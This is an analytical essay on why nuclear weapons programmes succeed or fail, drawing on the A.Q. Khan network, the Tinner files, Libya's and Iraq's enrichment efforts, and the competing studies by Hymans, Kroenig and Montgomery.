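| 1995 | Pakistan has a weapon that a fighter jet can deliver | Burr |

The sources disagree about when Pakistan first had a bomb. Khan may have counted a set of finished parts as a weapon, while Burr looked for one that the air force could use. Khan also had a motive to give early dates for his own laboratory's work.

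If those dates are roughly right, the HEU did little to speed up the programme. Khan's laboratory reached 90% enrichment within about two years of the gift, and Pakistan kept the Chinese uranium in storage until 1985. By Khan's account, when Pakistan offered to return it, China said to keep it as thanks for help with centrifuges. Zia had wanted the uranium as insurance against losing the enrichment plant. That insurance may have been very valuable to Pakistan, but since nobody destroyed the plant, the benefit does not show in the dates.

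The uranium hexafluoride may have saved more time. Rajiv dates the shipment to 1978, the year Khan's laboratory began enriching uranium, and part of it had already been enriched to some degree. Dennis's claim does not cover this material.

How much the design helped Pakistan is harder to tell. The Wisconsin Project argues that it let Pakistan make and test parts one by one, then test the whole device with a dummy core. But Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission ran its first cold test a year before Khan's laboratory did, even though Khan's staff seem to have taken the lecture notes. If the commission did not have the Chinese papers, Pakistani engineers could manage without them, but it may well have had them or received other Chinese advice.

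The commission then conducted 24 cold tests between 1983 and 1995, using several designs. Like the Soviet and British teams that began with the American design, Pakistan's engineers still had to do a great deal of experimental work. This supports Dennis's argument that they had to develop much of the skill themselves.

Politics may also explain the slow progress. The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and under a 1985 law it could continue aid only if the president certified that Pakistan had not assembled a nuclear device. Pakistan therefore had a reason to stop just short of a finished weapon. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports a claim that China tested a bomb for Pakistan in 1990, but a senior Pakistani weapons scientist rejects it in *Eating Grass*. If China did conduct the test, Pakistan would have gained something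 far more useful than drawings, and Dennis's claim would understate China's help.

Dennis is probably right about the HEU, but "minimal effect" is too strong a claim about the design. The design could have saved Pakistan a year or two, which would be consistent with everything in the table, and nobody can say how quickly Pakistan would have progressed without it.

### The Tinner files

The network had other weapon designs besides the one in the papers from Libya. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted computer files from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, engineers whom they suspected of supplying parts for Libya's programme. Albright reported in 2008 that investigators had found designs in the files for more advanced weapons than the one in Libya's papers.

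A senior IAEA official told the Pakistani government about the designs, and its officials realised that they must have come from their own arsenal. Khan denied being the source, telling a news agency that "there is no truth to it" (*Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?*, Christian Science Monitor). Albright thought the designs would have been ideal for Iran and North Korea, which were struggling to develop warheads for their missiles, but he had no evidence that either had bought them.

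The family also worked for the CIA. Urs Tinner said in a documentary that he told the agency in 2003 about equipment on its way to Libya, according to Swissinfo. Agents soon afterwards seized Libya-bound centrifuges at an Italian port. A Swiss court ruling confirmed that the Tinners had worked for the United States, Arms Control Wonk (2010) reported. Albright believes that the CIA pressured the family into cooperating, most likely in 2003, and that the family apparently never told the agency about the weapon designs.

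In 2007 the Swiss cabinet had the files destroyed. Pascal Couchepin, a minister, later explained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep the plans and that terrorists might obtain them, Swissinfo reported. A parliamentary panel replied that there had been no immediate danger to the country's security, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

In December 2008 copies of some of the destroyed files turned up at the federal prosecutor's office, according to the annual report of GPDel, the parliamentary oversight committee. The government wanted to destroy these too, but a court wanted them as evidence. Swiss cantonal police raided the offices of the federal police and took a safe containing the key to the documents, the German broadcaster DW reported. Prosecutors eventually received versions with filler text replacing the sensitive passages. The authorities kept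 58 pages on making nuclear weapons until the Tinner case was over and then destroyed them, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

Copies held by smugglers are much harder to find than those held by a government that was trying to destroy them. The senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people with the designs, and Albright thought it unlikely that the family had stored them only on the seized computers. In its 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information "existed in electronic form, enabling easier use and dissemination". The inspectors found it "more disturbing" that this included information on weapon design. They also learned that members of the network had held a substantial amount of information on making nuclear weapons, some of it more recent than a related document found in Iran.

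Inspectors can account for HEU by measuring it, but they can't know how many copies of a computer file remain, even after sealing or destroying every copy they find. A copy may also be useful to a later owner even if its first owner can't use it. Libya gave up its papers before it had any HEU, but another buyer could keep a file for years while training engineers and building an enrichment plant.

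## Iraq and Libya: what purchased equipment achieved

Libya's warhead papers came as an extra with a much larger purchase, an entire plant for enriching uranium. Iraq also spent heavily on foreign nuclear technology. Both governments had oil money and found companies willing to sell to them, so their programmes are a good test of the claim that a state can build a bomb with money and imported hardware alone. Neither state built one. Libya never enriched any uranium, and Iraq made only a few grams of material suitable for a weapon. But both programmes ended early, Iraq's when a US-led coalition bombed its nuclear sites in January 1991 and Libya's when the government gave it up in December 2003, so what either would eventually have achieved is partly guesswork.

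### What Libya bought

Libya had ample raw uranium for nuclear weapons. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake from Niger. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) gives the uranium content as 1,587 tonnes, about 160 times the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that the agency counts as one significant quantity.

Libya could not turn this yellowcake into the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges need. In 1984 it ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company. The IAEA's 2008 report dates the acquisition to 1986, but the earlier report says that most of the equipment arrived in 1994 and that, according to Libya, one module never arrived. Libyan staff assembled part of the plant but never ran it, and it could not have made hexafluoride anyway.

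Libya therefore had to buy hexafluoride from A.Q. Khan's network. It explored a purchase of 20 tonnes but received only about 2, which would contain roughly 1.4 tonnes of uranium. By the IAEA's measure, this was enough centrifuge feed for about a seventh of a bomb, although Libya had enough yellowcake for 160.

Libya had just as much trouble with the centrifuges themselves. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, and Libya told inspectors that they never produced a working machine. Few records of this period survive. In its 2008 report, the IAEA calls Libya's account "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase inspectors use when they have no credible evidence against a statement but too little evidence to confirm it.

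Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. A senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry to use it. Talks resumed in 1989, and Khan's network delivered drawings and some components in January 1991. Libyan leaders thought the information was worth less than they had paid. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told inspectors that they had seen this equipment and received some of it.

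In 1995 Libya went back to the network. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges of a basic type and parts for 200 more. Its staff completed their first successful test of a single machine by October 2000, more than three years after deliveries began. They then began installing three small cascades but had finished none by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya said it never put uranium in any of the machines.

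Libya ordered more centrifuges before it had these results. In September 2000 it received two of a more advanced type, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. The network arranged for manufacturers and suppliers in 13 countries to provide the parts, which began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. No rotating parts arrived, so Libya could not have assembled a single centrifuge from the shipments.

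### Incomplete deliveries and missing people

In a New York Review of Books review of *Unclear Physics*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's history of both programmes, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes that Libya bought a "turn key" facility, which should have needed less expertise to operate, but could never get it to work. The IAEA's findings suggest that Libya never had a complete facility to operate. Even an experienced crew could not have enriched uranium with the advanced machines, because their rotating parts were missing and a consignment of equipment for handling uranium hexafluoride never arrived. Libya's failure is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that hardware is useless without skill.

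Libya's lack of skill is clearer from how it used what it received. Its staff took three years to get one basic centrifuge running, although the network had delivered 20 of them already assembled. Earlier training had also gone badly. In the mid-1980s Libya sent four students abroad to study fluorine chemistry, which is needed to make uranium hexafluoride, but they attended only three months of a one-year programme. The IAEA also provided instructors for courses in nuclear physics and engineering, but according to Bernstein they gave up because nobody came to the lectures.

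A buyer without experts also struggles to judge what it is being sold. In 1986 engineers in Germany drew up detailed designs for a small reprocessing plant and three related facilities. As Crail explains in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, they knew that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. The copies that reached Libya left out the core and most sensitive parts, and the numbering on the two storage boxes suggested that others were missing. Libya, which had not even chosen sites for the buildings, said it had received nothing else.

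In February 1991, Libya set up a scientific committee to check Khan's centrifuge drawings, but the drawings had arrived a month earlier and Libya had already made the deal.

Iran bought from the same network as Libya, and IAEA experts found that the two countries' centrifuge designs had features in common. Iran took 19 years to get from its first delivery to testing a complete cascade, whereas Libya gave up six years after its first assembled machines arrived. Libya's progress after 1997 was therefore not unusually slow, and it might have had a working cascade by the 2010s if it had continued. Its record in the 1980s is much worse, since it had a resident expert for about a decade and apparently got no results.

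### The 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor

Iraq began by buying a large research reactor, known as Osirak or Tammuz-1, from France in 1976. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) gives three estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Iraqi scientists had calculated a maximum of 2 kg a year. French estimates were reportedly about twice that, and Israeli estimates about four times. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between one and four years to make the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, assuming that neither the agency's inspectors nor the French noticed.

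Specialists disagree about whether Iraq intended to do this. Albright reports the common view that Iraq wanted to use its imported facilities either to produce plutonium secretly or as models for secret copies. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, argues that Iraq wanted the reactor to develop know-how that it could use later if it acquired a more suitable reactor outside inspection. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, an article about her research in The National Interest, describes Iraq's political momentum towards a weapon before the raid as "inconsistent at best".

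Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led Iraq's enrichment work, told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had a motive to present the programme as a response to Israeli aggression, but the dates support his account, since Iraq formally decided in late 1981 to develop enrichment for making HEU.

The raid destroyed a reactor but left Iraq with its scientists, whom the government then assigned to a larger and more secret project. Iraq also tried to replace the reactor. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), talks with France about rebuilding it broke down, and Iraq began designing its own in 1984 or 1985. It let the project lapse in mid-1988, still at the design stage, because enrichment had priority for resources.

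Braut-Hegghammer accepts that Israel's raid on the reactor also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Whether the raid delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on how hard Iraq would have tried to build one if Israel had not bombed the reactor, which nobody can know.

### Ten years of enrichment work

Iraq chose its main enrichment method to suit the skills it had. In 1981 its scientists compared the options and recommended electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve slightly more. The United States had used the method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and later declassified much of the technology. Albright reports that the Iraqis liked it partly because the equipment was large and static, and so easier for inexperienced engineers than machines with fast-moving parts. They thought gas centrifuges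 would be too difficult.

Even so, progress was slow. Iraq did not hire a Yugoslav firm to build its first production plant, at Al Tarmiya, until 1987. Iraq planned to make 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year there and began building a copy of the plant at another site without foreign contractors. By August 1990 Al Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule.

Iraq tried to buy low enriched uranium abroad, outside international inspection, to speed up its production. Its scientists estimated that each plant would produce about three times as much enriched uranium if it started with this material instead of natural uranium. Al Tarmiya might have produced its first 15 kg in 1992 with a stock of low enriched uranium, and in 1993 or later without one. Inspectors concluded that Iraq had failed to buy any.

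In August 1987, after a quarrel, a group under Mahdi al-Ubeidy left Jafar's organisation, where it had been working on gaseous diffusion, and later began the centrifuge programme. The group came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, whose ministry already bought conventional arms and missile technology from German businessmen. These businessmen introduced the group to German centrifuge experts. Albright considers the experts' help between 1988 and 1990 essential to the group's steady progress.

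By January 1991 Iraq had spent more than $1 billion trying five ways to enrich uranium. The table combines Albright's account with the IAEA's findings.

| Method | Position when the bombing began |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Close to producing HEU, but the first 15 kg was at least a year away |
| Gas centrifuges | Close to making basic machines and linking a few together, but a few years from a working plant |
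| Chemical enrichment | Laboratory work, with plans for a pilot plant |
| Gaseous diffusion | Abandoned in 1989 |
| Lasers | No significant progress |

Iraq's centrifuge team achieved more with two or three years of foreign help than Libya's did in about ten. One likely reason is that Iraq had engineers who could use the advice. But it also had several German advisers and access to their industrial contacts, whereas Libya's programme seems to have relied on one man.

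Iraq still had almost no weapons material. The IAEA (2003) told the Security Council that Iraq had been "at, or close to, the threshold of success" in electromagnetic separation and basic centrifuges, but had probably made no more than a few grams of usable material. The FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports that this included about five grams of plutonium, which Iraqi scientists separated in three laboratory campaigns. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, about 1,600 times as much.

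The IAEA meant a technical threshold, which is easy to confuse with being close to a bomb. Albright thought problems with Iraq's separators made full production at the two plants unlikely for many years.

### The crash programme of 1990

Iraq did have HEU that it had not made, in the fuel of research reactors supplied by France and the Soviet Union. IAEA inspectors kept track of it. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, the leadership ordered its scientists to recover this uranium and build one weapon within six months. The research organisation NTI reports an IAEA estimate that they could have extracted around 25 kg of HEU, slightly less than one significant quantity.

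Iraq's crash programme to build a bomb from reactor fuel was the closest either country came to being given fissile material. It was several months behind schedule when bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991. Albright judges that Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of that year, roughly 10 to 16 months after the order. In the IAEA's 1996 report, the earliest date for a first device using HEU that Iraq had produced itself is late 1992. The reactor fuel might therefore have brought a first bomb forward by about a year, but would not have provided a second.

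Once Iraq had the material, the delay came partly from a lack of know-how and partly from work on the material itself. The fuel was not ready to use, and Iraq originally planned to extract the uranium and enrich part of it further. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme, said that the weapons group had also considered using the uranium without further enrichment.

The weapon was also unfinished. In 1988 Iraq formally decided to build one, aiming to finish it in 1991, but its first design was much too heavy for its missiles. The programme's staff produced 1,572 technical reports, including a basic design in July 1990. They planned extensive experiments to gain confidence in their designs without a nuclear test. But according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), Iraqi officials later said they had not set up an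 experimental programme to check the options they had identified by calculation. The IAEA concluded in 2003 that Iraq had made major progress on weaponisation but still had "significant hurdles to overcome".

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that inspectors learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, from Iraqi officials. Kamel had just defected, and the government was releasing documents it had hidden. The IAEA had finished removing the fuel in February 1994. It had accounted for all of it, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war. Safeguards had therefore kept an accurate count of the material, but the count would not have stopped a government that had decided to seize the fuel and accept the consequences.

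Iraq's position after 1991 was almost the reverse of Libya's, since it kept its nuclear experts but lost its equipment. Inspectors destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and about 1,900 pieces of equipment. In 1993 the CIA thought Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, although Albright put the number of key people at only a few hundred. The CIA estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough fissile material for a bomb if sanctions and inspections ended. Albright thought Iraq could cut this to less than a year by buying the material illegally, or perhaps to a few weeks if it had already made all the other parts.

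These estimates assume that Iraq mainly lacked fissile material, having already learned much of the rest. Iraq did not rebuild its programme, so the estimates were never tested. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they visited 106 sites in two months and found no sign of nuclear activity. Laboratories at most of the former research and manufacturing sites had deteriorated so badly that they would have needed substantial renovation before work could restart. Iraq's experienced workforce had produced no new programme in more than a decade, but the country was under sanctions throughout and under close inspection until 1998, so this does not show that its scientists had lost the ability.

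### State capacity and control over scientists

Braut-Hegghammer mainly argues that Iraq's stronger state explains why it came close to a bomb and Libya did not. She calls Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi personalist dictators, meaning rulers who dominate decisions at the expense of formal institutions. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, she explains that Saddam divided Iraq's state into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled much of Libya's in pursuit of a "stateless state". In both countries, weak institutions made it hard for the leader to supervise the scientists and burdensome to manage them in detail.

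Almost every initiative in Libya's nuclear programme stalled immediately, mainly because the programme could not find enough staff, according to a summary of her findings by the VCDNP (2017), a Vienna research centre that hosted a seminar on her book. The authorities nevertheless believed that they were only five years from a bomb. According to the IAEA, Libya also changed the government bodies in charge of the programme many times between 1986 and 2003, and told inspectors that it had lost administrative records as a result.

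Iraq had capable scientists, but the regime hindered them. Bernstein recounts that the authorities arrested and tortured Hussein Shahristani, one of the programme's leaders, for supposed political deviation. When Jafar tried to defend him, they put Jafar under house arrest, where he continued to direct parts of the work. Kamel, who later ran the programme, had no technical training and set absurd deadlines. The scientists kept him happy with reports he could not understand. They were often unsure what their mission was, and adopted "Unclear Physics" as a motto after a secretary accidentally typed it at the top of a letter.

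The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* challenges the usual assumption about how much oversight and control regimes such as Iraq's and Libya's have over their weapons programmes. The 1987 quarrel in Iraq's programme is a good example. By Hamza's account, Ubeidy boasted to Kamel that his diffusion project could separate uranium, Kamel asked for proof, and Ubeidy failed and blamed Jafar for not supporting him. Many inspectors instead attributed the split to a personality clash and to the belief in Ubeidy's group that electromagnetic separation was going too slowly. In either case, the group received a new site and patron, and the programme had two rival leaders.

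Rivalry and fear alone do not explain failure. Pakistan had two competing nuclear organisations and built a bomb. Stalin put the head of his secret police in charge of the Soviet project, which also succeeded. Braut-Hegghammer could reply that those states had stronger institutions beneath the leader, since she argues that a personalist ruler needs a robust state to succeed.

Some of the evidence for her argument about state capacity is independent of the outcome. An observer in the 1980s could have seen the empty lecture rooms in Libya and predicted trouble. Without such evidence, "state capacity" could become another label for whatever went wrong, as "tacit knowledge" sometimes does. But Iraq also had many more trained scientists than Libya, and a comparison of two countries cannot show how much of the difference came from their institutions and how much from education. The two are also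 connected, since a government with working institutions finds it easier to train people and keep them.

### War, sanctions, fraud and motive

The 1991 war best explains why Iraq's programme ended. In United Nations notes of a 1995 meeting with Kamel, an IAEA official says original Iraqi documents attributed the end of the programme to damage from the coalition's raids. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. That is plausible, though Iraq had repeatedly missed its own deadlines and might have continued to do so. The 1991 war does not explain why Iraq had so little material after nearly ten years of enrichment work. The war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 may have slowed the programme by diverting money and engineers.

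Sanctions explain part of Libya's delay. The 1992 embargo kept Libya's first order of centrifuge equipment in Dubai, and Libya did not renew its contacts with the network until 1995. But the embargo began only as the foreign expert was leaving, and by then Libya had gone a decade without a working machine. The embargo also does not explain why staff took three years to run one of the centrifuges that arrived in 1997.

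The seizure of centrifuge equipment at an Italian port came in 2003, after Libya had been trying to enrich uranium for about twenty years. It may have influenced Gaddafi's decision to renounce the programme, and it certainly kept Libya from receiving everything it had ordered.

There is less evidence about sabotage. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief mentions covert action against Iraqi scientists and against technology on its way to Iraq, and Bernstein refers to assassinations before the 1981 raid. Neither estimates how much time Iraq lost. Despite the attacks, Iraq built up a workforce of thousands over the following decade. The IAEA's reports on Libya do not mention sabotage.

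Libya may also have been cheated. It paid for information that it considered overpriced, plant designs with the central parts missing and centrifuges that could not spin. Some of this may have been delay rather than fraud, since the network was still making deliveries when Libya gave up. Iraq was a more careful customer. An IAEA briefing in the UN's *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997) describes an unsolicited offer of help to Iraq. The country's intelligence service thought the offer worth pursuing, but its atomic energy commission was warier and asked for samples. If Libya was easy to cheat because it had too few people who could test such offers, then the fraud was partly a result of its lack of know-how and not a separate explanation.

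Weak motivation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Braut-Hegghammer herself says that both countries failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb his top priority, and Bernstein suspects that Saddam wanted one only some of the time. A half-hearted government and an incapable one can leave very similar records of missed deadlines and unused equipment. Gaddafi's order for 10,000 centrifuges suggests that he was serious, but he had plenty of oil money. Training enough engineers to run the centrifuges would have taken years of steady attention from his government. It is unclear whether Libya failed to do this because it could not or because Gaddafi did not care enough.

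## Management, state institutions and foreign help

Libya's record alone cannot show whether its government was incapable or did not care enough, but comparing it with other programmes might help. Hymans compared all seventeen programmes and concluded that the later ones usually lacked good management, which depends on a country's political institutions. Two other political scientists, Matthew Kroenig and Alexander Montgomery, studied many of the same countries to find out whether foreign help makes a bomb more likely, and reached nearly opposite answers.

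### Why later programmes took longer

Later nuclear weapons programmes were slower and failed more often than early ones, even though nuclear technology had spread widely since the 1940s. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Six states gave up, and Iran's project was unresolved when Hymans wrote in 2012.

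Hymans measures a project's length from when a state's leaders decide to pursue a bomb, which leaves out countries that only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Nazi Germany. He counts the project as ending at the first successful nuclear test, in rare cases when an untested weapon enters service, or, if the project fails, when the state abandons the goal. Most of his dates come from a dataset by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He warns that all such datasets are quite unreliable, partly because governments keep these projects secret, but says that the others show the same trends.

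The 17-year average is drawn from 5 years for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea. Hymans counts North Korea's project up to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure. Counting up to the 2006 test instead, and accepting Burr's judgment that Pakistan barely had a weapon in 1987, lowers the average to about 15 years. That is still twice as long as the early projects took, though South Africa was about as fast as Britain and France.

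The failures are harder to interpret. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor six years after the project began, and war ended Iraq's project after nine years. Syria had less time than early successful projects took on average, and Iraq had about as much as China, so neither case shows that the project would have taken 17 years.

### Professional scientists and meddling rulers

Hymans also rejects lack of experience as an explanation for the slowdown, since most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they decided to seek a bomb. He doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause, because the slowdown began in the 1970s and inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. This argument about timing is weaker against Gheorghe's theory that suppliers formed a cartel, because she dates the change to about 1975.

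Hymans does not think poverty explains the failures either. The states that succeeded had an average income per person of $3,773 (in 1990 international dollars) when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. But income is a poor measure of a country's ability to build complicated machinery. Libya and Iraq had oil money but far fewer engineers than a European country.

Hymans argues that nuclear projects work well when scientists and engineers control their own work, because they can then make decisions on technical grounds, and their professional pride and nationalism motivate them to finish. Whether rulers allow this depends on the kind of state they run, which Hymans describes with two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, strong institutions deter politicians from interfering in technical decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a "big man" rules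 through personal authority, and officials expect him to interfere. If such a ruler badly wants a bomb, he is likely to interfere more, which may delay it.

China seems to contradict the theory. Mao Zedong was hostile to bureaucracy and the country was poor and in turmoil, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political loyalty. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on farms and crippled China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished the bomb before the Cultural Revolution began.

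President Tito explicitly ordered a nuclear bomb in 1974, but Yugoslavia never built one. Many Yugoslav scientists had trained in Western laboratories, as had scientists in almost every successful programme. But thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers then left for jobs in the West, and some of those who stayed did not want to build a bomb and tried to restrain the military programme.

Argentina's experience shows how a ruler can misjudge foreign expertise. In 1948 President Juan Perón put Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, in charge of a secret project to produce controlled nuclear fusion. Perón later announced a breakthrough, but Richter had misread his own experiment. The head of Argentina's physics association said he would serve Perón only as a member of Richter's firing squad. This was not a weapons project, but a government seeking a bomb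 could make the same mistake.

Hibbs (2013), in a review of Hymans's book, emphasises that leaders must organise and direct a programme towards specific, realistic outcomes. This differs somewhat from Hymans's lesson, since scientists left to themselves may pursue whatever interests them. Braut-Hegghammer, writing about Iraq and Libya, thinks weak institutions made it hard for the rulers to supervise their scientists, whereas Hymans thinks they made it easy for rulers to interfere. A ruler could both neglect a programme and interfere in it, by ignoring it for years and then setting an absurd deadline, but the two accounts suggest different remedies.

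Other specialists have praised the book but questioned its explanation. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) reports that Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations, and that Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that bad and meddling leaders caused the failures. The theory is also hard to refute, because Hymans says only that neopatrimonial states usually take longer and fail more often, and he attributes China's success to one manager's brilliance. A fair test would require someone to grade each programme's management without knowing its outcome.

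### Kroenig's evidence that foreign help works

Kroenig defines "sensitive nuclear assistance" as helping a state design or build nuclear weapons, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. He excludes help with reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges and missiles. He expects sensitive assistance to save the recipient money, design work, and trial and error. It may also let the recipient finish before other governments can react.

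The clearest example of foreign help is Israel, which in 1958 had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists, and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. Kroenig dates Israel's first weapon to 1967.

For a broader test, Kroenig compiled yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, and required at least two sources for each transfer. He found twelve recipients. Three of them (25%) had acquired a bomb by 2000: China, Israel and Pakistan. Six of the other 144 countries (about 4%) had also acquired one.

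Recipients may differ from other countries in many ways, so Kroenig used a hazard model, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study survival. The model estimates the chance that a state without a bomb will acquire one in a given year. It adjusts for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade. The effect of assistance takes the form

risk with assistance = risk without assistance × e^b,

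where e is about 2.718 and b is a number estimated from the data. Kroenig's estimate of b was 2.09, which makes the risk about eight times as high, an increase of 711%. A state with an invented 1% chance of getting the bomb each year would have a chance of about 8% with help.

Many countries never wanted a bomb, so Kroenig repeated the analysis for the 18 that had weapons programmes. The estimate of b fell to 1.48, which means assistance made the risk about 4.4 times as high. This figure is more relevant for judging what a programme lacks, but it is very imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 17 times. Kroenig also matched recipients with the most similar non-recipients and found that assistance made the risk about thirteen times as high.

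Domestic industry mattered even more in Kroenig's main model. States that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons that other states had. Industrial capacity is therefore another possible explanation for the slowdown Hymans describes, since most early projects were in industrial countries and most later ones were not.

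By contrast, countries that received foreign help to build research or power reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire a bomb. Kroenig suggests that they may have accepted civilian technology in exchange for giving up weapons. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance draws attention away from how such assistance supports non-proliferation.

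### Montgomery's evidence that it often does not

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive technology between 1958 and 2002 and judges that they had limited success. He attributes this to many recipients having little "absorption capacity", the general ability to adopt a technology from elsewhere, which includes money, organisational maturity and the ability to focus and experiment. A design also reflects the country it came from, so a buyer without suppliers of precision parts may struggle to use a design by engineers who could easily order them. Montgomery adds that the states that seek help are often the least able to benefit from it.

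Montgomery uses A.Q. Khan's network to show how help can slow a programme down. Pakistan had intended to build a simple centrifuge but switched to a more complicated one based on plans Khan had stolen. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Kemp estimated that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple ones on their own. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficult design. Montgomery quotes Khan's view that both countries lacked the industry, skilled workers and expertise they needed.

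Buying from the network also made its customers easier to detect. The customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies that learned to recognise one programme's purchases could look for similar purchases by others. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed his customers' programmes and was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation.

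That conclusion seems too strong for Iran. Its purchases led, after a slow start, to an enrichment industry that could quickly have produced enough uranium for a bomb. Iran might have reached that capacity sooner with a simple centrifuge of its own, but nobody knows whether it would have tried to develop one. The comparison for Pakistan is also uncertain, because two years is an average from other countries, some of which had much stronger industries.

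### Why the studies disagree

Kroenig asks whether a state ever gets the bomb, while Montgomery focuses more on whether help speeds up the work. Both can cite Pakistan, which received a great deal of help and succeeded, but took 18 years by Hymans's count. The table combines Hymans's list of projects begun after 1970 with Kroenig's list of states that received help.

| Country | Start | Years | Outcome | First sensitive assistance |
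|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned | 1997 |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned | None |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded | 1974 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded | None |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned | None |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned | 1979 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded | 1997 |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned | 1976 |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 when Hymans wrote | Unresolved | 1984 or later |
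| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned | No firm evidence |

Of the seventeen projects on Hymans's list, eight received sensitive assistance at some point, and four of those produced a bomb. Nine received none, and six of those succeeded. The aided projects therefore succeeded less often, but the unaided successes include the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had far more industry than most recipients. Kroenig's model adjusts for industry, which helps to explain why it still shows a benefit from assistance among states with programmes.

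The results also depend on which countries count as recipients. Japan is on Kroenig's list because France helped it with reprocessing, but it never launched a weapons project. Including it is reasonable in a study of whether assistance leads to weapons, but it can't help show whether assistance speeds up a project. Egypt is also on the list, although Kroenig elsewhere says it tried and failed to find a supplier.

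Kroenig's data end in 2000, so North Korea counts as a country that received foreign help but did not build a bomb. Extending the data to include the country's 2006 test would add a fourth success to his three. Yet Montgomery points out that the test used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not materially speed it up.

With so few successes, one or two countries can decide the result. Kroenig's finding held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. He did not find this surprising, since only one successful recipient then remained. Still, thousands of yearly observations cannot make up for having only three successful recipients.

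The results could be biased in either direction, because states do not receive help at random. If struggling programmes are the most likely to seek foreign help, it will seem less useful than it is. But suppliers also choose whom to help, and Kroenig found in related work that they tend to help countries with which they share an enemy. Such countries may be unusually determined to get a bomb, which would make help seem more useful than it is. Matching cannot remove either bias completely, because Kroenig had no measure of determination or of how well a programme was run.

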